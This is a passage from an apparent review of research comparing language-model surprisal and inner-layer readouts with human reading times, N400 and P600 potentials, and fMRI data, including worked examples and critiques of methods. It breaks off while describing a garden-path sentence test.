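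Older models had more obvious failures. *How well does surprisal explain N400 amplitude under different experimental conditions?* (2020) ran the sentences from eleven experiments through two recurrent networks. Both gave "defendants" a lower surprisal than "sheriffs" after "prosecutors accuse", consistent with the smaller N400 that "defendants" produces in people. Adding "rarely" before "accuse" shrinks the N400 difference between the two nouns, but neither network's surprisals showed this effect.

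*The more human-like the language model* compared 43 transformers and found that OPT-6.7B and GPT-J fit the N400 best. Both have roughly fifty times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, which fits reading times well. The better a model's predictions matched the N400, the more surprisal outperformed raw probability, which supports a logarithmic link to probability for the N400 as well.

### Scaling in opposite directions

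These studies suggested that larger models might fit the N400 better even though they fit reading times worse, but the studies used different models and methods. *Better Language Models Better Model the N400, but not Reading Time* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2026) made the comparison within one model family. It used surprisals from Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at different points in training, to predict data from nine N400 studies and four reading-time datasets.

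| Human measure | First 2 billion training tokens | After 2 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Reading times | More training improves the fit | More training and larger size worsen the fit |
| N400 | Poor fit, with no change | More training and larger size improve the fit |

The extra training improved the N400 fit most for the larger models. Michaelov and Bergen also tracked the models' scores on language benchmarks. Up to two billion training tokens, the models mainly got better at simple next-word prediction, and after that increasingly at producing text that makes sense. The researchers suggest that reading times reflect surface statistics, while the N400 reflects meaning more strongly.

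This agrees with Michaelov and Levy's argument that the eyes move on before the brain has fully processed a word. It also agrees with a 2023 study by De Varda and Marelli, in which smaller models better predicted early eye-movement measures and larger models better predicted late ones. The flat start for the N400 is harder to explain, because Frank and colleagues' models were trained on far less text and still fitted the N400 better as they improved.

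Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag brain activity by several seconds. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (Lin and Schuler, 2025) tested 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families on scans of 78 people listening to Natural Stories. The scanner took a measurement every two seconds, so the researchers spread each word's surprisal over the following seconds with a standard curve for the blood response. The larger the model, the worse its surprisals predicted activity in the brain's language areas.

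They found the same trend in a smaller dataset of people reading short passages, but it was no longer significant when they averaged over participants. Their regressions also left out word frequency. This may have favoured small models, because their surprisals still depend a good deal on frequency.

Inverse scaling therefore isn't limited to reading times. The short time available before an eye movement can't be its only cause, because people in the scanner didn't have to decide when to move on from a word in the stories. Lin and Schuler suspect the same cause as for reading times, which is that larger models predict rare words too well.

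Other fMRI studies have found that larger models fit brain activity better, but those studies used the models' internal vectors instead of surprisal. Surprisal is one number per word, while a vector contains hundreds or thousands, and a regression can give most weight to the ones that vary with brain activity. The same model can therefore look more or less humanlike depending on whether researchers use its vectors or its surprisal.

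The kind of text may matter as much as the kind of measurement. The reading-time and fMRI datasets consist mostly of connected prose, while many N400 experiments use sentences written for the experiment, with endings that range from expected to absurd. These sentences probably contain few of the names and rare words on which large models differ most from readers, and a better model should more reliably tell a sensible ending from an absurd one. If the text does matter, larger models might also fit reading times better on the N400 sentences.

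Results from Chinese show that text or genre could make such a difference. Zhu and colleagues found that larger models predicted reading times better in a corpus based on a novel, but in two other corpora the fit peaked early in training and then declined, most steeply for the largest models. The novel was the only narrative text, so the effect of genre can't be separated from the effects of other differences between the corpora. Recording reading times and the N400 for the same sentences, and testing one family of models on both, would separate the effect of the measure from that of the text.

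### Associated but unexpected words

After a sentence about someone leaving a restaurant, "menu" is strongly associated with the context but is unlikely to be the next thing that person opens. Such cases are rare in natural prose. Krieger, Brouwer and colleagues (2025), in *On the limits of LLM surprisal as a functional explanation*, used three German experiments designed to separate a word's association with its context from its expectancy, or how likely it is to come next.

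| Sentences, in English | Readers | Effect on the N400 | Effect on the P600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone "sharpened" or "ate" the axe, with a clause in between about stacking wood or watching a movie | 40 | Larger for unexpected words and for unassociated words | Larger for unexpected words only |
| John entered the restaurant, left the restaurant or entered the apartment, and soon "opened the menu" | 26 | Larger only after the apartment | Larger in both implausible versions, after a correction |
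| Someone "dismissed", "weighed" or "signed" the tourist, after a paragraph that repeats "tourist" | 30 | No difference | Larger the less plausible the sentence |

The second experiment corrects for overlap between the N400 and the P600. Because the N400 is negative and the P600 is positive, they can cancel out on the scalp when they occur at the same time.

Krieger and colleagues took surprisals from three German models: LeoLM, with 13 billion parameters, and two versions of GPT-2, with 876 million and 176 million. For each reader, electrode and moment, they regressed the voltage on surprisal. They then averaged the predicted voltages for each type of sentence and compared the pattern with the recorded one. In a standard test, surprisal was a significant predictor in every experiment and time window with every model, except in one case with the smallest model. But the comparison showed that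 the predicted patterns were often wrong, and that the predicted differences between sentence types were too small throughout.

With the axe sentences, the two larger models roughly reproduced the N400 pattern, but they also predicted a small effect of association on the P600 that people didn't show. With the menu sentences, LeoLM gave "menu" a higher surprisal when John had left the restaurant than when he had entered it. That is sensible given what happens in restaurants, but it predicts an N400 difference that readers didn't show. The smallest model gave "menu" nearly the same surprisal in both situations, so it matched the N400. None of the models accounted for the P600 in these sentences. With the tourist sentences, the larger models again predicted N400 differences that people didn't show, and no model reproduced the P600 difference between "weighed" and "signed".

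Surprisal thus fitted neither potential consistently, and association affected it most in the smallest model. Krieger and colleagues argue that the N400 is a poor measure of how unexpected a word is, and that researchers should use the P600 instead because association leaves it unchanged. The experiments support the first claim better than the second. LeoLM came closest on the P600 but still missed much of its pattern. The evidence that surprisal predicts the P600 in ordinary sentences is also mixed. Frank and colleagues found no effect, but De Varda and colleagues later found one in the same recordings with GPT models. Each potential can also mask the other where they overlap, so an early P600 might have hidden a small N400 difference after "left the restaurant".

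These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that larger Pythia models fit the N400 better. In most sentences, the more likely word is also the more associated one, so a model can fit the N400 by capturing either property. The gap in *Strong Prediction* supports the same conclusion as the menu sentences, since people's N400s to related words such as "incorrect" were smaller than surprisal predicted.

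### Dividing surprisal between the N400 and the P600

If the two potentials respond to different things, no single number per word can predict both. *Neuromodulation of prefrontal cortex promotes deep processing during language comprehension* explains that many current theories assume people process a word both shallowly, from local cues, and more deeply, from syntax and the wider context. Li and Futrell (2024), in *Decomposition of surprisal*, turn this idea into a formula that divides surprisal into two parts.

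Their example is "The storyteller could turn any incident into an amusing antidote". A reader may at first take the last word for "anecdote", which fits the context and looks similar. Li and Futrell describe this first impression as a probability distribution over the words the reader might take the input $x$ to be. It combines how probable each word $w$ was beforehand, $p_0(w)$, with how different it is from the input, $d(w,x)$:

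$$p_\lambda(w) \propto p_0(w)\, e^{-\lambda d(w,x)}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the depth of processing. At zero, the reader ignores the input and relies on expectation, and at very high values the reader sees exactly what is on the screen. The first part of a word's surprisal, shallow surprisal, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original expectations to the reader's first impression, and it should predict the N400. The rest, deep surprisal, should predict the P600.

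Suppose, with made-up numbers, that "antidote" has a probability of 1/1024 in this context, or 10 bits of surprisal, and "anecdote" has a probability of 1/4. All other words look too different to matter.

| Possible reading | Probability before | Weight for similarity to "antidote" | Product | Probability in the first impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "anecdote" | 1/4 | 1/16 | 16/1024 | 16/17 |
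| "antidote" | 1/1024 | 1 | 1/1024 | 1/17 |

The divergence from the earlier probabilities to the first impression is then

$$\tfrac{16}{17}\log_2\tfrac{16/17}{1/4} + \tfrac{1}{17}\log_2\tfrac{1/17}{1/1024} \approx 2.1 \text{ bits}$$

That leaves about 7.9 bits for the P600. If the word had been "hearse", also with 10 bits but with no likely lookalike, the first impression would already be "hearse" and all 10 bits would go to the N400. The recorded potentials follow this pattern, with "hearse" producing only an N400 and "antidote" producing a smaller N400 followed by a P600.

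Li and Futrell used GPT-2 to estimate the expectations and asked GPT-3 to suggest words that the writer might have intended. In trial-by-trial data from three experiments, shallow surprisal predicted the N400 in all three and deep surprisal predicted the P600 in two. Ordinary surprisal did not predict the P600 in any of the three.

However, the tests leave a lot of freedom, because Li and Futrell chose $\lambda$ separately for each experiment by looking at which simulated pattern seemed right. The values ranged from 0.6 to 2. The theory would be easier to refute if it predicted in advance how deeply people will process a given set of sentences. GPT-2's errors also affect the simulations. When a sentence swaps roles, so that the customer has served the waitress, people show a P600 but no N400. The simulation produced an N400 as well, because GPT-2 assigns too little surprisal to the anomaly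 in such sentences.

Krieger and colleagues instead favour retrieval-integration theory, in which the N400 reflects retrieving a word's meaning from memory and the P600 reflects fitting that meaning into the sentence. An associated word is easier to retrieve whether or not it makes sense, which directly explains the menu sentences. Li and Futrell hold that the N400 and P600 add up to surprisal, whereas Krieger and colleagues hold that the P600 alone is the better measure of it. On either account, a model's final surprisal can't match both potentials where they diverge.

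### What the N400 can say about meaning

A good N400 fit does not show that a model builds up the meaning of a sentence, even though the N400 has long been the standard measure of semantic processing. In the menu sentences, the smallest model matched people's N400s because its predictions hardly depended on whether John was arriving or leaving. LeoLM's predictions did depend on it, which made its fit worse. For a claim about meaning, the difference in LeoLM's surprisals between arriving and leaving is better evidence than the N400 match, and measuring it requires no brain recordings.

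Even this difference may come from patterns in text, such as people in stories opening menus after they arrive. In *Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks*, Trott, Michaelov and colleagues (2026) raise the same problem for research on people. If language statistics can predict a human response, experimenters have to rule them out as the cause before attributing the response to another kind of knowledge. An N400 effect alone is therefore weak evidence of deeper comprehension in people too.

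The fit also does not identify the mechanism. Recurrent networks and transformers carry information forward in quite different ways, yet *Revenge of the Fallen* (2024) found that recurrent networks can match transformers at predicting measures of human comprehension.

At most, these studies support the conclusion that the predictions of larger models depend more on the situation a text describes and less on simple association. Testing whether a model first retrieves a word's meaning and then integrates it requires examining the model's intermediate states, not only its outputs. Krieger and colleagues suggest looking for something like the N400 in a model's early layers and something like the P600 in its late ones.

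## Reading predictions from a model's inner layers

Looking for something like an N400 in a model's early layers, as Krieger and colleagues suggest, requires a number from each layer to compare with the human recording. The usual choice is again surprisal. A transformer normally predicts the next token only from the state after its last layer. But the states after earlier layers are lists of numbers of the same length, so one can apply the final prediction step to any of them and see which tokens come out as likely.

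### From a layer's state to a surprisal

This shortcut is the logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. If $h_\ell$ is the state after layer $\ell$, the probabilities for the next token are

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

LN is the rescaling that the model applies to its last state, and the matrix $W_U$ turns a state into one score per token. Softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total, so that the results sum to 1. All of these steps belong to the model already, so the logit lens needs no training. The surprisal of the next word $w$ at layer $\ell$ is then

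$$s_\ell(w) = -\log_2 p_\ell(w)$$

A model with 12 layers therefore gives 12 surprisals for each word, and the last is the ordinary one.

The model learned $W_U$ for its last state, however, and an earlier layer may store the same information in a different arrangement. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, adds a correction for each layer:

$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}\big(\text{LN}(h_\ell + h_\ell A_\ell + b_\ell)\,W_U\big)$$

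Its developers train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ on ordinary text to bring each layer's prediction as close as possible to the last layer's. Neither lens uses human data.

Suppose the logit lens gives "remained" a score of 0 at some middle layer and gives the only two other candidate words scores of 1 and 2. Raising $e$ to these scores gives 1, 2.7 and 7.4, so "remained" has a probability of about 0.09, or 3.5 bits of surprisal. If the tuned lens's correction makes the three scores equal, the probability is 1/3 and the surprisal is 1.6 bits. The layer's state is the same in both cases, so the surprisal at a middle layer depends on the lens as well as on the model.

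### Early layers and fast measures

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025) asked whether larger models fit reading times worse only because researchers had always used the last layer. They applied the logit lens to 21 models from the GPT-2, OPT and Pythia families, with 14 million to 66 billion parameters and 6 to 64 layers. They also used published tuned lenses for 14 of the models. Their human data covered 17 combinations of text and measure, and the measures included self-paced reading, gaze duration, the Maze task and the N400. For each layer, they measured how much the current word's surprisal improved a regression that already contained length, frequency and the surprisals of the two preceding words.

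The table shows some of the average log-likelihood gains with the logit lens, in thousandths.

| Text and measure | First fifth of layers | Second fifth | Third fifth | Fourth fifth | Last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Stories, self-paced reading | 23.59 | 23.75 | 21.16 | 13.37 | 7.11 |
| Natural Stories, Maze | 1.63 | 4.26 | 8.22 | 18.19 | 31.81 |
| Dundee, gaze duration | 16.49 | 17.75 | 17.41 | 15.13 | 10.44 |
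| ZuCo, gaze duration | 34.84 | 35.39 | 31.97 | 23.08 | 9.75 |
| An N400 study from 2007 | 0.85 | 3.31 | 9.87 | 23.22 | 27.72 |

Surprisal from the second fifth of the layers explains about 4.6% of the variance in self-paced reading times that the other predictors leave unexplained, compared with 1.4% for the last fifth. Maze times for the same stories show the opposite pattern. The Natural Stories self-paced times may be the misaligned version, since the paper appeared in the same year they were corrected, but surprisal from early layers also best fits gaze durations in three other corpora.

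Kuribayashi and colleagues explain the pattern by timing, much as Michaelov and Levy explain the success of bigram surprisal. On Kuribayashi and colleagues' account, early layers correspond to the quick, shallow processing that precedes an eye movement or a key press, and later layers correspond to the slower processing that uses more context and underlies Maze choices and the N400.

The scaling trend also depended on the choice of layer. With each model's best layer instead of its last, larger models generally fitted the human data as well as smaller ones or better. Across the 34 combinations of dataset and lens, the average correlation between model size and gain was significantly positive. Even at their best layer, though, larger models fitted the Maze times for Natural Stories worse than smaller ones did. Kuribayashi and colleagues conclude that large models contain smaller, more humanlike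 ones.

They also compared every layer's surprisals with those of a bigram model and with the final surprisals of OPT-66B, the best predictor of text in their set. The deeper the layer, the less its surprisals resembled the bigram model's and the more they resembled OPT-66B's, with correlations between depth and resemblance of −0.92 and 0.95 respectively. On Dundee, switching from the last layer to the best one reduced the regression's errors mostly on long and infrequent words, which large models predict too well.

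### Choosing the layer in advance

This comparison favours large models, because a model with 64 layers has more chances to fit well than a model with 12. Kuribayashi and colleagues also chose the best layer using the same data on which they measured its fit. The resulting bias is too small to explain all of the gains. On the data used for fitting, a useless predictor adds about 0.5 to the total log-likelihood on average, and the best of 64 useless predictors would add about 3. Spread over the roughly 10,000 words of Natural Stories, that is 0.3 thousandths per word, while the early and late layers differ by more than 16 thousandths. The scaling trend is more vulnerable to this bias because it compares the best layers of different models.

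A fairer test chooses the layer on some texts and evaluates it on others. Hayakawa and Saggion (2026), in *Reader Proficiency Shapes Layer-wise Surprisal Profiles*, used gaze durations from people reading twelve short texts in English as a second language. They tested twelve models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, choosing the layer on eleven texts and predicting gaze durations on the twelfth. They did this separately for readers with large and small vocabularies. The chosen layer predicted better than the last one in 21 of 24 comparisons, so the advantage of inner layers extends to new texts. But the improvement was tiny. For Llama 3.1 70B and the readers with larger vocabularies, the average error in the logarithm of gaze duration was 0.0831 without surprisal, 0.0824 with the last layer's surprisal and 0.0816 with the chosen layer's.

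The same study asked whether the best depth differs between readers. It summarizes a model's layers by their average position, weighting each layer $k$ of $N$ by its log-likelihood gain $\Delta_k$:

$$\text{Predictive Depth} = \frac{\sum_k k\,\Delta_k}{N \sum_k \Delta_k}$$

In ten of the twelve models, Predictive Depth for gaze duration was greater for the 228 readers with the smallest vocabularies than for the 276 with the largest. Hayakawa and Saggion suggest that people who know fewer words rely on context earlier. However, the average difference was only 0.024, less than one layer in a 32-layer model, and two Gemma models account for nearly two thirds of it. The difference between reading measures is more consistent. For the readers with large vocabularies, Predictive Depth was greater for total reading time than for gaze duration in all twelve models, by 0.050 on average.

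### Exceptions to the pattern

The early layers' advantage mostly disappears outside the English corpora. Kuribayashi and colleagues repeated the analysis on gaze durations in 13 languages with five sizes of a multilingual model, XGLM. The last layer was rarely the best, but when the layers were divided into five equal groups by depth, the best group was the fourth or fifth in eleven languages. The two exceptions, Hebrew and Russian, had very small gains throughout. Choosing the best layer turned a negative scaling trend positive in only four languages. They suspect that multilingual models process other languages through English in their middle layers. That can't be the full explanation, because XGLM's early layers also did worst on the English texts.

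The link between fast measures and early layers has exceptions in English as well. For one set of filler sentences from an earlier experiment, later layers best fitted both self-paced reading times and gaze durations. An exploratory analysis of the UCL corpus, which consists of sentences from novels, looked at second-pass gaze duration, the time readers spend on a word when they come back to it. The gain was 242 thousandths in the first fifth of the layers and 4 thousandths in the last fifth. If slow measures corresponded to late layers, the last fifth should have shown the larger gain. The first fifth also best fitted the P600, contrary to Krieger and colleagues' suggestion. Kuribayashi and colleagues accept that the pattern holds mainly for the four standard measures. Hayakawa and Saggion cite later work by Kuribayashi's group in which deeper layers do better on syntactically difficult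 sentences.

### Weak predictions or humanlike ones

Since early layers resemble a bigram model, they may fit reading times only because they predict text poorly. Michaelov and Levy found that bigram surprisal is among the best predictors of ordinary reading times, even though a bigram model has no layers and no representation of the sentence. Kuribayashi and colleagues liken the early layers' limited use of context to the limits of human working memory, but any predictor that depends mostly on the last word or two would have the same similarity. One could separate these explanations by checking whether the early layers still improve the fit when the baseline includes bigram surprisal.

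Part of the advantage might come from the number of tokens in each word. Riccio and Maturo (2026) report in *The Depth of a Prediction* that applying the logit lens to GPT-2 or OPT before the first layer gives the next word an enormous surprisal. Kuribayashi and colleagues left out that readout, but the layers just after it may have a milder form of the same problem. If every token gets a similar, very high surprisal, a three-token word has about three times the surprisal of a one-token word. The baseline controlled for the number of letters but not the number of tokens.

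Results with the tuned lens fit this suspicion. In the second fifth of the layers, the gain for Natural Stories self-paced reading falls from 23.75 to 14.53. For the N400 in the UCL corpus, the gain in the first fifth falls from 57.45 to 11.31, and the largest gain comes from the last fifth instead. The tuned lens was available for fewer models, so the comparison isn't exact. With the tuned lens, early layers still fit most of the reading times better, so their advantage is not just an artefact of the cruder method, though its size remains uncertain.

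### The depth at which a prediction settles

Choosing one layer for a whole dataset also ignores differences between words. A model may settle on its prediction for one word in the first few layers and keep changing its prediction for another until the last. Riccio and Maturo measure this with resolution depth. In a model with $L$ layers, let $c_i$ be the number of bits by which layer $i$ changes the word's surprisal, whether up or down. Then

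$$D = \frac{c_1 v_1 + c_2 v_2 + \dots + c_L v_L}{c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_L}, \qquad v_i = \frac{i - \tfrac12}{L}$$

Here $v_i$ is the position of layer $i$ on a scale from 0 at the bottom of the network to 1 at the top. Resolution depth $D$ is the average position of the changes in surprisal, weighted by their size. If the surprisal changes by the same amount at every layer, $D$ is 0.5.

The table shows two invented words in a model with four layers.

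| Word | Before layer 1 | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | After layer 4 | Resolution depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settles early | 18 bits | 11 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 10 bits | 0.16 |
| Settles late | 18 bits | 18 bits | 17 bits | 14 bits | 10 bits | 0.72 |

The four layers sit at positions 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8. The second word's surprisal changes by 0, 1, 3 and 4 bits, so its resolution depth is

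$$\frac{0 \times \tfrac18 + 1 \times \tfrac38 + 3 \times \tfrac58 + 4 \times \tfrac78}{8} \approx 0.72$$

Both words end at 10 bits, so ordinary surprisal predicts the same reading time for both, other things being equal.

Riccio and Maturo tested whether readers spend longer on words for which the model's prediction settles in later layers. They applied the tuned lens to ten GPT-2, OPT and Pythia models and used eight English reading corpora with 81,957 words. Their baseline was much stricter than Kuribayashi and colleagues'. It included bigram surprisal, the number of tokens, the uncertainty before the word, the total change across the layers, and surprisal from the best single inner layer, chosen without looking at the test data.

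Adding resolution depth for the word and the one before it improved predictions on held-out text by 0.26 millinats per word (p = 0.001), where a millinat is a thousandth of the natural-log unit. This gain is about 2% of what ordinary surprisal adds to a simpler baseline. Words that settled late took longer to read, as did the words after them. On the OneStop corpus, where GPT-2 did best, a one-standard-deviation increase in resolution depth was associated with go-past times 0.6% to 1.3% longer on the word and 1.1% to 1.6% longer on the next.

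Two controls test whether such a gain could arise without a trained model's sequence of layers. Riccio and Maturo first shuffled all the layers except the last and recalculated resolution depth, and the gain disappeared (−0.02). They then tested four networks with untrained weights, which also produced no gain (−0.03), compared with 0.22 for trained models read with the same logit lens. The effect therefore doesn't come from the architecture or from the way the tokenizer splits words.

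It is less clear whether the gain would appear in other texts. The pooled figure of 0.26 counts every word equally, whichever corpus it comes from. A random-effects analysis, which treats the eight corpora as a sample of possible corpora, gives an average gain of only 0.07 (p = 0.37). For a new corpus, it predicts a result between a loss of 0.93 and a gain of 1.07. Without OneStop, GPT-2's gain nearly disappears, and Pythia's gain depends mostly on Natural Stories.

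Part of the variation has a statistical cause. Two extra coefficients make predictions on new text slightly worse unless they capture something real. The penalty is about $1/n$ nats per word for a corpus of $n$ words. In the smallest corpus, which has 1,305 words, it is about 0.77 millinats, three times the effect itself. Shuffled resolution depth incurs the same penalty, so subtracting its result removes it. The average across corpora is then 0.23 millinats (p = 0.016), and the difference is positive in seven of the eight. This is reasonable evidence that resolution depth contains some information about reading, but not that adding it will improve predictions for a new text.

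Resolution depth may be informative because it reflects a word's average surprisal over all the layers, and not because of when the model settled on its prediction. The average gained 0.14 by itself, and resolution depth added only 0.10 beyond it (p = 0.067). Riccio and Maturo suggest that the average may simply be a better estimate of how predictable the word is to people. The shuffled control doesn't exclude this explanation, because a word's resolution depth and its first and last surprisals together determine the average if surprisal falls steadily, but not when the layers are out of order.

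The result also depends on the lens. With the logit lens and controls calculated the same way, the gain fell to 0.01 when Riccio and Maturo left out the readout before the first layer. The tuned lens did better, but its developers have since described the published versions as severely undertrained, and nobody has repeated the analysis with better-trained ones.

### Predicting reading times from the whole state

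Surprisal reduces a layer's state to one number, but the state may contain other information about reading. In *Probing for Reading Times*, Tsipidi, Kiegeland and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict reading times directly from the states of the multilingual model mGPT, which has 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per state. They penalized large coefficients to keep the probes from memorizing the data, and tested the probes on held-out text in five languages.

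The table shows how much each predictor reduced the average squared error of a baseline, in squared milliseconds. The figures are comparable only within a row.

| Corpus and measure | Ordinary surprisal | State of the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Provo, first fixation | 2.3 | 17.9 (layer 2) |
| Provo, gaze duration | 40.0 | 57.2 (layer 2) |
| Provo, total reading time | 290.6 | 198.1 (layer 2) |
| MECO English, gaze duration | 51.0 | 139.9 (layer 5) |
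| MECO Turkish, gaze duration | 186.9 | −14.1 (layer 24) |

In English, states from early layers predicted early reading measures better than surprisal did, but for total reading time on Provo, a single surprisal value predicted better than a state of 2,048 numbers. In the other languages, surprisal often did as well as the states or better, and for Turkish gaze durations even the best layer's state predicted slightly worse than the baseline. The results varied widely between parts of the data, and many of the differences from the baseline were not significant.

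Tsipidi and colleagues showed that most of these predictors did better than the same predictors fitted to shuffled reading times. The states therefore have some relation to the times, but this relation may not depend on anything the model learned. Even an untrained network gives different words different states, and a probe could use those differences to learn which words take longer to read. The researchers lacked the computing power to run untrained models for comparison and name this as a limitation.

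Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025) showed how much an untrained model can explain when they re-examined the claim that larger models' states fit human data better, in *Vectors from Larger Language Models Predict Human Reading Time and fMRI Data*. Larger models have longer states. The smallest Pythia model they used has 512 numbers per state and the largest has 5,120, so a regression on the largest has ten times as many predictors. This alone can make a large random network useful to a regression. The network mixes the current word with earlier ones in thousands of arbitrary ways, and some of the mixtures will happen to correlate with reading times.

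Lin and colleagues compared trained and untrained Pythia models on three reading-time and two fMRI datasets, at four depths in the network. Even without training, larger models predicted the human data better on four of the five datasets. They then subtracted the untrained model's correlation from the trained model's to isolate the contribution of training. That contribution shrank as the models grew, significantly in 14 of the 20 combinations of dataset and depth. On three datasets, it fell to zero at a few billion parameters.

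Lin and colleagues suggest that language models and human readers may be substantially misaligned, and that the misalignment grows with model size. Their results support the need for untrained baselines better than they support this conclusion. The Provo corpus has only about 2,700 words, fewer than the 5,120 numbers in the largest Pythia model's state. The researchers split their data by individual observations. If different people's times for the same word ended up in both the fitting and the test data, a large enough regression could learn a separate time for nearly every word. It could do this with any set of distinct states, trained or not, so training would seem to add nothing even if the trained model resembled a human reader. The baseline also left out word length and frequency, which a regression could partly recover from an untrained model's states.

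### Timesteps in Mamba

Some models contain a quantity that researchers can compare with reading times without a lens or a probe. Mamba is a language model that carries a running memory from word to word instead of using attention. At each token, every layer computes a timestep $\Delta$, which determines how much old memory it keeps and how much new input it takes in. A memory slot that keeps half its content over a timestep of 1 keeps only an eighth over a timestep of 3, because $0.5^3 = 0.125$. *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* treats this timestep as the model's processing time for the word.

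In the Natural Stories corpus, the timesteps of one layer in the largest Mamba tested explained 22% of the variance in average reading times, about the same as GPT-2 surprisal (21%). Simpler predictors also explain most of this variance. Adding the timesteps of the smaller Mamba's best layer to a regression that already contained word length, frequency, position and GPT-2 surprisal raised the explained variance only from about 53% to 54%, though the improvement was significant on held-out data.

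The direction of the effect does not fit very well with treating timesteps as processing time. With GPT-2 surprisal in the regression, a longer timestep in that layer went with *shorter* reading times on the word itself and longer ones on the next two words. The layers that worked best for Natural Stories were also not especially good for OneStop. Timesteps have an advantage over lens readouts because the model uses them to update its memory, so their meaning in the model is clear. This does not show that they mean the same thing in a reader.

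### Changes of mind in decision tasks

The idea that a model's layers resemble the stages of a human decision has also had a test outside reading. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, used questions with a tempting wrong answer. The capital of Illinois is Springfield, but Chicago is the better-known city. At each layer, they used the logit lens to compare the two answers:

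$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Chicago})$$

A positive value means that the layer favours the correct answer. From these values, the researchers calculated how strongly a model favoured the wrong answer before switching to the correct one, and the layer from which it consistently favoured the correct one. The other tasks included classifying atypical animals, such as whales, and judging whether an argument is valid when its conclusion conflicts with common belief.

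The 18 language models ranged from 124 million to 405 billion parameters. They generally reached the correct answer in later layers when there was a tempting alternative. On the capitals, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B ranked the tempting city higher in earlier layers and the correct one higher in later layers. Throughout their layers, the smallest GPT-2 ranked the wrong city higher and the largest Llama ranked the correct one higher. In many cases, adding measures of the change across layers to the last layer's probabilities improved predictions of people's accuracy, response times, typing or mouse movements. Adding them to a middle layer's probabilities often improved predictions too.

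These results make it more plausible that the course of a forward pass contains information about human difficulty, but they are weaker evidence that models and people go through the same stages. The human data on capitals cover only 42 questions, and a little-known capital may be hard for a person and a model for different reasons. Hu and colleagues also tested many combinations of model, measure and task, and a good number showed almost no relation to the human data. The findings may not carry over to reading, because a person answering a question knows there is a decision to make, while someone reading "remained" in a story doesn't have to choose between answers.

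### Whether reading data validate the lenses

None of these results shows that a lens reveals what a layer is predicting. In normal use, a transformer doesn't turn the state after an inner layer, such as layer 6, directly into probabilities. A readout from that layer describes what the model would predict if the remaining layers were missing, or if the lens's correction replaced them. That description may be useful, but evidence for it has to come from the model. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to using human answers as a standard of faithfulness applies to reading times too.

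If we chose a lens by its fit to reading times, we would choose the wrong one. In the early layers, the logit lens fits the Natural Stories reading times better than the tuned lens does, although the tuned lens is trained to approximate the model's own output. Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found that the most likely tokens in Pythia's early layers under the logit lens were mostly brackets and other symbols, which readers would not expect as the next word. Yet early-layer surprisals, averaged over a set of models that included Pythia, fitted reading times better than late ones. This is possible because the regression uses only the probability of the word that appears, not the lens's other predictions.

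The human data also do little to show which readout is right, because predicted reading times can barely change even when the readouts give very different surprisals. In one of Hayakawa and Saggion's texts, the word "improves" had a surprisal of 1.57 at the last layer of Llama 3.1 70B and 8.87 at the best-fitting inner layer. Regressions based on the two layers predicted the same gaze duration, about 354 milliseconds, while readers actually spent about 279.

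A lens can also miss information that a layer contains. In Tsipidi and colleagues' experiments, the states of layers 2 and 5 predicted English gaze durations best, but surprisal from the logit lens predicted them best at layer 24. The tuned lens could add word-frequency information that the layer itself doesn't represent, because its constant $b_\ell$ raises or lowers the scores of particular tokens regardless of the text.

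The shuffled and untrained controls do support the narrower claim that some of the information in the readouts comes from what the model learned and from the order of its layers. A researcher can therefore use layerwise surprisal to predict human data, as long as they choose the layer in advance and compare the results with those from bigram surprisal and an untrained model. To claim that GPT-2 predicts at layer 6 that the sentence will end after "lamb" and changes that prediction at layer 10, they would have to alter the state at layer 6 and check whether the output changes accordingly.

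## Testing with sentences that mislead readers

Ordinary prose is an easy test for surprisal. Researchers estimate the slope, in milliseconds per bit, from the same kind of text they then use to measure the fit, so almost any positive slope that improves the predictions counts as support for surprisal. Sentences like the one about the lamb are also rare in stories and newspapers, so a model could predict their reading times badly and still show a good average log-likelihood gain.

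Constructed sentences allow a stricter test. If every bit of surprisal adds the same amount of reading time, whatever makes the word surprising, then the slope relating surprisal to reading time in easy sentences should also predict how much people slow down on hard ones. Because the prediction is a specific amount of time, researchers can measure whether it is too small by a factor of two or of twenty.

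### A slope from easy sentences

Most of this research uses three kinds of garden-path sentence. In each of them, "remained" shows that the reader has misread an earlier verb.

| Usual label | Misleading version | Control |
|---|---|---|
| NP/S | The girl found the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl found *that* the lamb remained relatively calm |
| NP/Z | When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm | When the girl attacked*,* the lamb remained relatively calm |
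| MV/RR | The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm | The girl *who was* fed the lamb remained relatively calm |

In the "fed" sentence, somebody has given the girl lamb to eat, and the girl stays calm. People slow down most on sentences of this kind, less on those like the "attacked" sentence, and least on those like the "found" sentence.

The test has five steps:

1. People read the misleading sentences and their controls, mixed with ordinary sentences called fillers.
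2. Researchers compute the surprisal of every word with a language model.
3. They fit a regression to the reading times of the fillers only, with surprisal, length, frequency and position as predictors.
4. They use this regression to predict reading times for "remained" and the next word or two, in both versions of each garden-path sentence.
5. They subtract the control's predicted time from the misleading version's, and compare the difference with the slowdown that people showed.

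Since "remained" has the same length and frequency in both versions, those predictors cancel in the subtraction. What is left is roughly

$$\text{predicted effect} \approx \beta^{\text{sur}}\,(s_{\text{misleading}} - s_{\text{control}})$$

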